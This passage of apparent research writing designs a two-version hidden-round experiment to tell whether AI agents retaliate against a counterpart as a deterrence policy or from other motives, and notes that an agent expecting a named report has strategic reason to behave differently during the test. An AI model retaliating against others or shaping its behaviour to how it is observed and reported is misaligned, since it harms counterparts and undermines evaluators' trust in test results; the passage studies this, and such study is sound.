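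Testing whether an agent retaliates as a policy, to deter targets that can predict its behavior, requires two versions of the hidden last round. In one, the agent learns that the target had tested a copy of it before dividing the credits. In the other, it learns that the target knew nothing about it and that nobody will use the result to predict other copies. In both versions the target has already taken its 60 credits, so an agent that considers only the effects of its present act should behave identically. If 40% of copies retaliate in the first version and 25% in the second, it is reasonable to attribute the difference of 15 percentage points to the policy. The other 25 points could come from retribution, inequity aversion, private expression, confusion or habit.

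If retaliation doesn't fall, deterrence could still be its function, though not its motive, because training among agents that could predict one another might have favored models that always retaliate.

The second version is hard to set up without deceiving the agent if the experimenter plans to publish. A report that a named model retaliates in secret makes that model easier to predict, so an agent that expects such a report has a strategic reason to retaliate during the test. The experimenter could promise the agent to publish only averages over many unnamed models.
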